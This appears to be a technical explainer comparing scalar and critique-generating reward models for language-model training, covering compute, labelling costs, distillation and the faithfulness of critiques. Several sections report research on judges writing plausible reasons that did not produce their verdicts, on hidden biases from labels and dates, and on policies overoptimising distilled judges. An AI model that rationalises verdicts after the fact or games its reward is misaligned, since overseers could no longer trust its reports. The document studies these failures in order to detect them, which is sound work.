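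According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses rules or test cases to score tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it has replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model that judges answers using written criteria. The same network serves as both policy and reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek used these rewards with GRPO to train specialist models, then trained the final model to reproduce what the specialists had learned.

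DeepSeek says the shared network makes the scores robust and requires only a small, diverse set of human annotations. It also makes the judge change whenever the policy does. If the experiments with reference judges are a guide, the main risk is a blind spot shared by the policy and the judge, because the reward would not reveal it.

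## What each costs in computation and human labels

A critique generator writes several hundred tokens before its verdict, so it needs modestly more computation than a scalar head and can take much longer to run.

### Arithmetic

A language model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter for each token it processes. This estimate excludes the computation that relates tokens to one another, which is small for short texts. The table applies the estimate to an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a prompt and answer totalling 1,000 tokens and writes 500-token critiques.

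| Method | Tokens processed | Operations, trillions | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 1,000 | 16 | 1 |
| One critique | 1,500 | 24 | 1.5 |
| Eight critiques that share the reading | 5,000 | 80 | 5 |
| Eight critiques that each read afresh | 12,000 | 192 | 12 |

When several votes start from identical text, the model can process that text once, store the intermediate results, and generate every critique from them. DeepSeek-GRM shuffles the answers before each vote, so it can reuse little beyond the stored results for the prompt.

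Wang and colleagues say that a scalar score takes about as much computation as generating one token, and a pairwise critique as much as generating hundreds. This leaves out the computation for reading the input, which makes up most of the arithmetic in the example, but it is a fair guide to the waiting time.

### Waiting time

The prompt and answer already exist, so the model can process all 1,000 of their tokens in parallel. But it has to write the critique one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip must load the model's weights from memory again, and these take up 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters stored in two bytes each.

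Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion operations and loads 3.2 trillion bytes per second, round figures for a data-centre GPU such as NVIDIA's H100. Reading the prompt and answer takes 0.04 seconds. Loading the weights takes 5 milliseconds per token, so writing 500 tokens takes 2.5 seconds. The critique generator does 1.5 times the arithmetic but takes about 60 times as long.

The chip does little arithmetic while loading the model's weights, so it has capacity to generate many critiques at once. Each time it loads the weights, it can add one token to every critique in the batch. Generating eight critiques in parallel for a vote takes only slightly longer than generating one, and a busy system can judge many answers per second even though each judgment takes seconds.

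*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) measures how closely running time follows the number of tokens. It compares a critique generator with a model of the same size that replaces the written critique with a much shorter series of internal steps. With five votes, the second model needed about one-ninth as many steps. It ran 8.2 to 8.8 times faster with standard software, and 6.1 to 7.0 times faster with vLLM, a program for serving many requests efficiently. When both models had to produce exactly 50 steps, their running times differed by 1.7%.

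The slowdown is much smaller over a whole training run because the run also spends time generating answers and updating the policy's weights, and some of the judging can happen alongside that work. *RRC* reports the following times for runs with 8-billion-parameter reward models on fixed hardware.

| Source of the reward | Hours |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry classifier | 8.2 |
| Verdict probability after a critique | 10.5 |
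| Wins against anchors | 10.6 |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes | 11.8 |
| Wins within the group | 13.2 |
| Wins within the group, 8 votes | 15.2 |

The slowest run took less than twice as long as the run with the classifier. Using eight votes instead of one added 11% to 15% to the running time, as expected if the system generates the votes in parallel.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap between the increase in judging time and the increase in training time. An 8-billion-parameter generative judge used 25.0 hours of judging time, compared with 2.3 hours for a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a scalar head, but the complete run took only 1.26 times as long (11.2 hours instead of 8.9). The generative judge was nearly five times as large and gave yes-or-no verdicts, so the comparison doesn't isolate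 the time needed to write critiques.

The reward model is trained only once. Wang and colleagues used 8 machine-hours to train a Bradley-Terry classifier, 24 for a regressor and 32 for a critique generator, on machines with eight GPUs each. The regressor was trained for two passes over its data and the classifier for one, so the gap between them comes more from the amount of training than from the design. Training a policy with REINFORCE took 64 machine-hours.

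### How many times the judge must run

Pointwise scoring takes one call to the reward model for each of the m answers in a group. Comparing every pair takes m(m − 1)/2 calls, and comparing every answer with n anchors takes m · n. With eight anchors, the counts are:

| Answers in the group | Pointwise | All pairs | Eight anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 64 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 128 |
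| 17 | 17 | 136 | 136 |
| 18 | 18 | 153 | 144 |
| 32 | 32 | 496 | 256 |

Using anchors takes fewer calls than comparing every pair only when the group has more than 2n + 1 answers, or at least 18 with eight anchors. For a group of eight, there would have to be three anchors or fewer. *RRC* presents anchors as the method that needs less computation, and gives the computation for comparing all pairs as proportional to m log m. That is the rate for sorting the answers, which takes fewer comparisons but relies on consistent verdicts. When every pair is compared, the number of comparisons grows with the square of m.

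*RRC*'s main experiments used eight answers and eight anchors, so the anchor method needed more than twice as many judge calls as comparing the answers with each other. It still finished sooner, even though writing the anchors took about an hour on 16 GPUs. This may be because the judge can compare an answer with the anchors as soon as the policy finishes it, while a comparison within the group has to wait for both answers.

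Pairwise calls are also longer because the judge reads two answers. If the prompt makes up 200 of the 1,000 tokens in the worked example, a pairwise judge reads 1,800 tokens and writes 500. Judging all 28 pairs then takes about 8 times as much arithmetic as giving the eight answers scalar scores, and 64 comparisons with anchors take about 18 times as much.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, counted the tokens that judges used in real training runs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with three passes over 2,560 prompts and eight answers per prompt. Each prompt had three to five written criteria, and every method used the same judge. The last column is the trained policy's average score on four benchmarks.

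| Judging method | Calls per group | Tokens per call | Total tokens, billions | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer alone | 8 | 1,070 | 0.07 | 56.1 |
| All pairs, one overall verdict (*RRC*) | 28 | 2,676 | 0.58 | 61.8 |
| All pairs, every criterion in one call | 28 | 2,408 | 0.52 | 62.2 |
| All pairs, one criterion per call | 112 | 2,321 | 2.00 | 63.0 |

Judging pairs instead of single answers used about eight times as many tokens, close to the estimate above, and raised the score by nearly 6 points. Asking about each criterion in a separate call nearly quadrupled the token count from there but added only 0.8 points. In both versions that judged individual criteria, the judge returned only its verdicts, so it read far more tokens than it wrote. Writing critiques would have taken much longer.

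These runs were small, with about 61,000 answers to judge in each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives an example of a large run, with 512 prompts per batch, eight answers per prompt and 100,000 batches. A pointwise reward model would score about 410 million answers, and a pairwise one would need 1.4 billion comparisons to cover every pair. At that scale, a reward model that runs twice as fast can save days of GPU time, so developers often store reward models' weights at lower precision.

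### What the labels cost

Human labels have no standard price. Scale AI, which hired the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, sets pay according to the project, the skills required and the local cost of living. The amount of work is easier to compare, because the same annotators provided all three kinds of label.

For each pair of answers, an annotator gave ten ratings (five per answer), chose one of seven preference options and wrote a justification of about 100 words. Annotators also had instructions to search the internet when they weren't sure whether an answer was correct. An annotator has to work out which of the two answers about 9.11 is right before giving a rating, a preference or a justification, so collecting ratings and preferences together should take much less work than collecting them separately. The justification adds the most work, since typing 100 words at 40 words a minute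 takes two and a half minutes.

When annotators disagree, each usable label requires more judgments. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators judge each of roughly 10,000 pairs. Removing the pairs without a clear winner left 7,118, so each usable preference required more than four judgments on average.

Annotators who give ratings need a shared standard. For *Z-Reward*, annotators scored images on four qualities, using a five-level scale with half points. The team gave them 15 to 20 examples of each level of each quality, or 300 to 400 examples, and kept adding difficult cases. After scoring, annotators compared images that had the same prompt and roughly the same score, and raised or lowered some scores by half a point. Reviewers then checked the results. Comparing two answers takes less preparation because a strict annotator and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer.

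Free-form justifications need cleaning too. Wang and colleagues discarded the 7.6% in which the annotator never stated which answer was better. In their comparison, the justifications took the most work and produced the least accurate reward model.

Labels from another language model can cost far less than human labels. Xie and colleagues spent about $2.43 on 3,766 labels from GPT-4o, less than a tenth of a cent each. Each label recorded whether an answer met one criterion. Members of the research team checked 600 of GPT-4o's decisions on a related dataset and agreed with 91%, weighted by importance. Most disagreements were about qualities such as completeness and clarity, so the cheap labels are less dependable for criteria that rely most on human judgment.

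### Is one critique worth 40 preference pairs?

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) estimates that one good critique by a language model is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. The team trained scalar reward models on human preferences, with a critique attached to each answer. With critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, 5,000 pairs gave higher accuracy on RewardBench than 40 times as many pairs (200,000) without critiques.

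Critiques by weaker models replaced fewer plain pairs. With critiques by Command R+, 5,000 pairs matched about 90,000 plain ones, a ratio of 18. The ratio was about 12 with critiques by the smaller Command R or by LLaMA2-70B-Chat. Each pair had two critiques, one per answer, so even the best ratio amounts to 20 plain pairs per critique.

The estimate comes from a 35-billion-parameter backbone that had not been tuned to follow instructions or preferences. On a tuned version, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy on harder chat from 73.9% to 82.5% but slightly lowered it in the other three categories. The benefit also shrank with more training data, and with 200,000 pairs, models trained with and without Command R+'s critiques were about equally accurate.

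The critique-trained model also had help at test time in the comparison, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote a critique of every test answer. A developer who used this reward model in RLHF would have to pay for a critique of every answer the policy wrote. The saving in human labels behind the 40-to-1 ratio would therefore come with much higher running costs. The study did not include training a policy with these reward models.

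The critiques may have helped only by passing on the opinion of Command R+, the stronger model that wrote them. In a test of this, Command R+ scored the answers itself from 0 to 10 and did much worse on reasoning and harder chat than the reward models trained with its critiques. But it got only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs right, where guessing would give 50%, and much of that result is probably due to tied scores being counted as errors. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the critiques passed on more than an opinion.

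Later results suggest that the quality of the pairs and the backbone can matter more than the number of pairs. The model trained with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques scored at most 85.3% in any RewardBench category, so the model trained on 200,000 plain pairs must have averaged less than that. Wang and colleagues reached 91.5% with 6,766 carefully cleaned pairs, an instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter backbone and no critiques.

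Researchers have since begun training reward models to reason, as Chen and colleagues did with RM-R1. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) uses a single objective to train both the model that writes the reasoning and the scalar model that scores it, so that the reasoning improves in ways that help with scoring.

### Distilling a critique generator into a direct scorer

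A developer can avoid paying for a critique at every call by distilling the critique generator, which means training a second model, the student, to reproduce its scores without writing anything. *Z-Reward* does this for images, with a teacher of 27 billion parameters and a student of 9 billion. The student's loss is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over scores:

loss = Σ q_T(s | x, c) · log [ q_T(s | x, c) / q_S(s | x) ]

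Here x is the input, c is the teacher's reasoning and s is a possible score, and the sum runs over all scores. q_T is the teacher's probability for a score and q_S is the student's. The student doesn't receive c, so it minimises the average loss by learning the teacher's score distribution averaged over c.

Suppose a text version of the teacher wrote the five critiques of answer B from the running example, ending in near-certain scores of 4, 4, 3, 4 and 1. The best student would assign a probability of 60% to a 4, 20% to a 3 and 20% to a 1. Its mean score would be 3.2, the same as the average of the five critiques, but the student needs only one pass to compute it. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, including the critique that gave B a 1.

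The table gives the percentage of image pairs that each model ranked as people did.

| Model | Reasons before scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 27B teacher | Yes | 89.6 |
| 27B trained on human scores | No | 81.4 |
| 9B trained in the same way as the teacher | Yes | 84.0 |
| 9B trained on the teacher's feedback on its reasoning | Yes | 83.1 |
| 9B trained on human scores | No | 74.6 |
| 9B student | No | 88.6 |

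The student outputs one token per judgment and is only 1 point less accurate than its teacher. It also beats both reasoning models of its own size, which write about 750 tokens per judgment. Its scores correlate with people's at 0.74, against 0.76 for the teacher. However, the student learned from full distributions, which carry more information than single human scores. The team didn't distil a teacher that scores without reasoning, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the teacher's reasoning.

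The student also worked as a reward. In a blind test on 400 prompts, people preferred images from the generator trained with it to those from the original generator, by a net margin of 41.3% of prompts.

Xie and colleagues trained a linear head on a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter language model to predict GPT-4o's yes-or-no labels for each criterion. On held-out science questions, the head's predictions matched GPT-4o's labels with a macro F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.44 for verdicts the same model generated. The hidden states evidently held information that was missing from the model's output.

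A policy trained with this head scored 0.643 on the criteria, compared with 0.594 for one trained with the 8-billion-parameter generative judge. GPT-4o also did the final scoring, which may favour the reward model trained on its labels. Heads on larger backbones matched GPT-4o's judgments slightly more often but trained worse policies. They scored more of the policy's answers near the ends of the scale, which left smaller differences for GRPO to learn from.

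A distilled scorer keeps most of the teacher's accuracy on familiar kinds of answers, and it can keep the teacher's uncertainty if it learns from the teacher's probabilities. It doesn't write a critique, and voting over repeated runs can't help because it gives the same score every time. It also can't take extra steps on a hard problem, so distillation is likely to lose more accuracy on long calculations than on questions of taste. The model in *Judging in Latent Space* is a compromise, since it still takes some internal steps before its verdict, and a separate process can turn those steps into readable text.

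A student reward model that agrees with its teacher on fixed answers may still fail when used to train a policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues also distilled text scorers, training direct judges to predict gpt-oss-120b's ratings, and the policies trained with those judges ended up badly overoptimised.

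## What each lets a person see about a judgment

Developers sometimes have to check a reward model's judgments by hand, for example when they filter training data or when strange answers start to score well. How much they can check depends on what the model outputs.

The Bradley-Terry classifier in the running example gives B a score of −2 and A a score of −6. Someone who sees only the −2 can't tell whether B is any good, because the zero point is arbitrary. The best model that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2-Preference gave RewardBench's answers scores from −33.50 to 2.65, a range in which −2 is near the top. A score is informative only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

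A regressor's 4 for B means "extremely helpful" regardless of the other answers. This matters when a developer has ten answers to each prompt and wants to keep good ones for the policy to imitate. Either kind of model can pick the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, but if all ten are wrong, the developer keeps a wrong answer. With a regressor, the developer can also set an absolute threshold, such as 3, which would discard all ten. Wang and colleagues recommend regressors for filtering for this reason.

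The regressor's scores have been called well calibrated on the weak grounds that its predictions typically stay between 0 and 4 and the levels have definitions. A model that returned 2.87 for every answer would also meet these criteria. A developer who relies on a threshold would do better to compare predictions near it with new human ratings.

Attribute outputs add some detail. Scores of 1 for correctness and 4 for verbosity would show that A is wrong and long, but not which sentence is wrong. A critique can identify the sentence, and anyone can check a claim such as "A gets the comparison backwards" by writing 9.9 as 9.90. Wang and colleagues therefore rate critique generators as the most interpretable design and the best suited to helping a person make the final decision. Their rating assumes that the critique is correct and influenced the verdict.

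### Correct verdicts with bad reasons

Suppose a critique generator correctly prefers response B, but its critique says only that B is "better formatted". A reader can see that the critique is poor. If it instead writes that B is right because 9.9 equals 9.90, the critique is correct too, but the model may have favoured B because B came first in the prompt, and then written a good argument for it. A reader can't distinguish this from sound judgment by reading the critique.

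*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (RM-NLHF) measured how often correct verdicts come with flawed critiques. For validation pairs from HelpSteer3, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the core arguments from the dataset's human critique and the generated one, then computed how well they matched. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. On maths problems, where lucky guesses are rare, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

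In one of the paper's examples, a judge correctly prefers one of two accounts of the French Revolution. It calls both factually correct and praises the structure of the one it prefers, but the human critic had objected to historical errors in the other.

A person can use the critique to check the verdict, because wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro picks the preferred answer in 82% of HelpSteer3 pairs, so 100 judgments should include about 61 correct verdicts with sound critiques, 21 correct verdicts with flawed critiques, and 18 wrong verdicts, nearly all with flawed critiques. A person who finds the critique sound can usually accept the verdict, but verdicts with flawed critiques are correct only slightly more than half the time.

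The checker has to spot the flaw, and language models are unreliable at this without a human critique to compare against. The RM-NLHF paper labels 49 critiques as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 45 of the labels when it compared core arguments with a human critique, but only 36 when it judged the critique directly. GPT-4o mini, judging directly, matched 13. However, the comparison gives a model no credit for noticing a real flaw that the annotator missed.

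*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured more finely how well models' reasons match people's. GPT-5 split HelpSteer3's human justifications into separate points, 19 models each listed their five main reasons, and another language model matched the reasons to the points one to one. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the human points. o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini matched only about half as many points as o3.

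One pair in that test consisted of two sets of advertisements with a 100-character limit. Both models chose the better set. o3's reasons were that the losing ads exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini cited the winner's emoji and its heading, which included the words "Under 100 Characters", but didn't check the length. A person skimming o3-mini's reasons could easily assume that it had counted the characters.

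### Training the reasons as well as the verdict

RM-NLHF gives a critique generator a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if the critique matches the human one. A wrong verdict gets no reward, however good the critique. Most preference data have no human critiques, so the method also trains a regressor, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the critique and the two answers. It keeps training MetaRM alongside the critique generator because a fixed version became less accurate as the critiques changed.

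The training set had 164,000 pairs. The paper reports an average of 64.8% on seven benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. The same model trained without the critique bonus averaged 61.6%, about 2 points less. The difference was larger when the two models served as rewards. The policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of comparisons with the other policy and lost 39%, averaged over four language-model judges.

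*EnGRICH* trains a helper model to list the points that a sound critique should cover, then to mark each one as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each mark, the critique's score is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

In the running example, a critique that says only that B is right makes one of the annotator's three points and scores 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. If it also claims that A's comparison is correct, it gets one of the missing points wrong and scores 2/(2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4, so misstating a point lowers the score more than leaving it out.

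EnGRICH used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only preference labels. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma backbone, it averaged 70.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% for ordinary GRPO on the verdict.

In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the critique generator lists the differences between the two answers before judging them. It labels each difference as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, judges both answers on each criterion and then gives a verdict. For A and B, the claim about 9.11 is material, while the thanks and the length are not. A larger model wrote the training examples. The team hid the answers from it while it wrote the criteria, so that it couldn't tailor them to favour one answer. They trained the critique generator on 50,000 such examples, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 comparisons. The reward was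 the correctness of the verdict multiplied by the share of reference evidence the critique generator had found.

The table compares training with and without a reward for reasons in three of these projects. All figures are percentages from tests based on HelpSteer3.

| Project | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Human points recovered (higher is better) | 21.1 | 37.2 |
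| *EnGRICH* | Correct verdicts with unreliable critiques (lower is better) | 25.8 | 17.1 |
| Chen, Huang and colleagues | Correct verdicts without the reference evidence (lower is better) | 22.5 | 4.6 |

Rewarding only the verdict can make a model's reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues' model recovered 25.1% of the points humans made before this training and 21.1% after it. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. In the RightDiff experiments, correct verdicts without the reference evidence rose from 10.8% to 22.5%, but a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this because accuracy improved slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1%.

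I would be cautious about how good the reasons became. RightDiff's 4.6% is the most impressive figure, but Qwen3.7-Max wrote the reference evidence for the test and another Qwen model wrote the training examples, so some of the agreement may reflect what Qwen models tend to mention. How good EnGRICH's critiques seem depends heavily on how one matches them. They look sound for 83% of correct verdicts by the measure in the table, but by another measure, on pairs that all the compared models judged correctly, their F1 agreement with human critiques was only 19%.

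### Whether the critique produced the verdict

A model can also learn to write good reasons that don't determine its verdict. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, their model began to give verdicts inconsistent with its reasoning.

The most direct test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Pan and colleagues list this as one way to measure faithfulness, which is how closely written reasoning corresponds to the computation behind an answer. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for general reasoning models, inserts reasoning that supports a different conclusion. In the running example, one could replace "9.9 equals 9.90" in an unfinished critique with "11 is larger than 9" and let the model continue. If the verdict switches to A, the text affects the verdict. If the verdict stays with B, the text may have no effect, or the model may have corrected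 the false statement. *RFEval* therefore also checks whether the model states a reason when it changes its position.

The closest evidence on critique generators comes from the rebuilt Critique-out-Loud model, whose scores barely changed when its critiques varied. Much of what those critiques contained therefore can't have affected the score.

When the model writes its verdict as text, the verdict is more closely tied to the last part of the critique. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) concludes that the verdict token only restates a choice already expressed in the prose, which fits the probability collapse found in *RRC*. A checker therefore shouldn't take a 99% probability for "B" as a sign that the case was clear. Explaining why the model wrote that prose is harder than explaining why the verdict followed from it.

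Experiments on general language models suggest that they sometimes settle on an answer before writing their reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction the probes had found changed the answer. The model then sometimes wrote false premises to support the new answer, or drew a conclusion that didn't follow from its premises. A judge that already prefers B could likewise write a critique with false premises or faulty logic to support that preference.

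The text can also influence the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into models' reasoning that led them to leave out items they normally mentioned. When asked why the items were missing, the models tended not to disclose the hint's effect. An explanation requested after the verdict is therefore weaker evidence than a critique written before it.

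In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed irrelevant labels on pairs of summaries but kept the texts fixed. Five judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared the summaries in each pair. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, but the labels could attribute one to an older extraction program. The judges first gave a verdict with the labels swapped, and then saw the true labels. Judges that gave a brief explanation with their verdict then changed it in 76% to 85% of cases.

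A stricter procedure reduced this to between 5% and 22%. The judge first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries from those notes alone, without editing them. Asking for the same four criteria without locking the notes hardly helped, and it did worse than the plain prompt when the team padded one summary with redundant text. The padding moved 9 to 14% of verdicts towards the longer summary with the criteria alone, 4 to 11% with the plain prompt, and at most 2% with locked notes.

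The explanations also changed a lot even when the verdict didn't. Tapwal and colleagues report a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations given with and without labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. That seems too high for an average distance between texts about the same summaries, so it may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably. They give no confidence intervals. The paraphrases were equally good, so a judge that had to choose had little to go on except the labels. Labels may therefore matter less when one answer is clearly better.

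*The Silent Judge* (2025) found similar shortcuts with other labels. Judges favoured answers dated 2025 over those dated 1950, and answers attributed to experts over those attributed to people in general, language models or unknown sources. If a critique mentions only an answer's clarity, the reader can't tell that the date helped the answer win.

### Do critiques help people check?

The classic experiment with human checkers is out of date as a guide to what models can do. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries that focused on one aspect of a text. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. People who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques also helped people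 find 50% more of the flaws that human writers had planted in other summaries to mislead the reader.

Most of the flaws that assisted people reported came from the model. The number of model critiques they used was about the same as the number of flaws that unassisted people found. If the total rose by half, assisted people must have contributed only about half as many flaws of their own as unassisted people did. They may have skipped flaws that the model had already listed, or they may have searched less. Which of these happened would matter if the model tended to overlook one kind of flaw.

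A model that finds more flaws also doesn't necessarily reach better verdicts. The critique task forced the model to criticise even perfect answers, so a separate yes-or-no output estimated whether an answer had any flaw. Saunders and colleagues compared models' ability to critique answers with their ability to detect flaws, and found signs that models could recognise flaws they didn't put into words. This gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. A critique that mentions no serious flaw is therefore weak evidence that the model detected none.

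The newer projects test whether critiques are useful by giving them to language models instead of people. In one RM-NLHF test, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised programs using critiques from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The revised programs passed 87.2% of the tasks in HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from a version trained only on verdicts. Two other language models also made better revisions with EnGRICH's critiques than with critiques from the methods it was compared with. These critiques evidently contain more that an editor can use. But Gemini is a much stronger programmer than the model whose critiques it read, so it may recognise false criticisms that would mislead a tired annotator, a risk these tests don't measure.

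### Inspecting a model that returns only a number

A scalar reward model gives no reasons, but developers can still study what it rewards. For instance, they can train a probe on its hidden states to find out whether those states contain information about an answer's length or correctness. An attribute output works much like a probe, except that training it usually changes the backbone too.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied 64 open-weight evaluators, nine of them scalar reward models. The main test gave 50 generative judges adversarial pairs in which the better-looking answer was the worse one. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. Probes trained with human labels on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%.

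That gain is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9% on this set. After the team removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore held some information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect, much like the unstated flaws in the 2022 experiments. On two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time, probing gave no advantage. Scalar reward models also score one answer at a time, so a probe probably wouldn't make them much more accurate, though it may still show what they represent.

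Like a critique, a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model used it. Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that one can decode a preference from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the model used that particular information to reach its verdict. They establish the first two but don't claim the third. They edited activations in 41 judges as the judges ran, which changed verdicts, and found internal pathways for position and length bias that they could switch off.

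A person can test what affects a score by making controlled edits to the answer, without access to the model's internals. Suppose the Bradley-Terry classifier scores A at −6. A might score −6.1 without the opening thanks and −1.5 with the comparison corrected. These scores can be compared because all three answers respond to the same prompt. They would show that the classifier's score depends much more on the comparison than on politeness, at least in this answer. Computing a scalar score takes little compute, so a developer could repeat the test on thousands of answers. The main difficulty is changing only one thing, since removing the thanks also makes the answer shorter.

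*RewardExplainer* (2026) combines such edits with written explanations. Given two answers and a target reward model's scores for them, it describes a behaviour that might explain why one scored higher. It then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and rescores both with the target model. If the lower score rises and the higher one falls, the result supports the explanation. The reasons a critique generator gives for its own judgments are rarely tested this way.

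Developers can use the same edits to test a critique. If a critique generator writes that A lost because of the decimal error, developers can correct the error, leave the rest of A unchanged and collect new votes. B might still win for being brief, but its share of the votes should fall. If that share doesn't fall, the error had little effect on the verdict, even though the critique described the error accurately.
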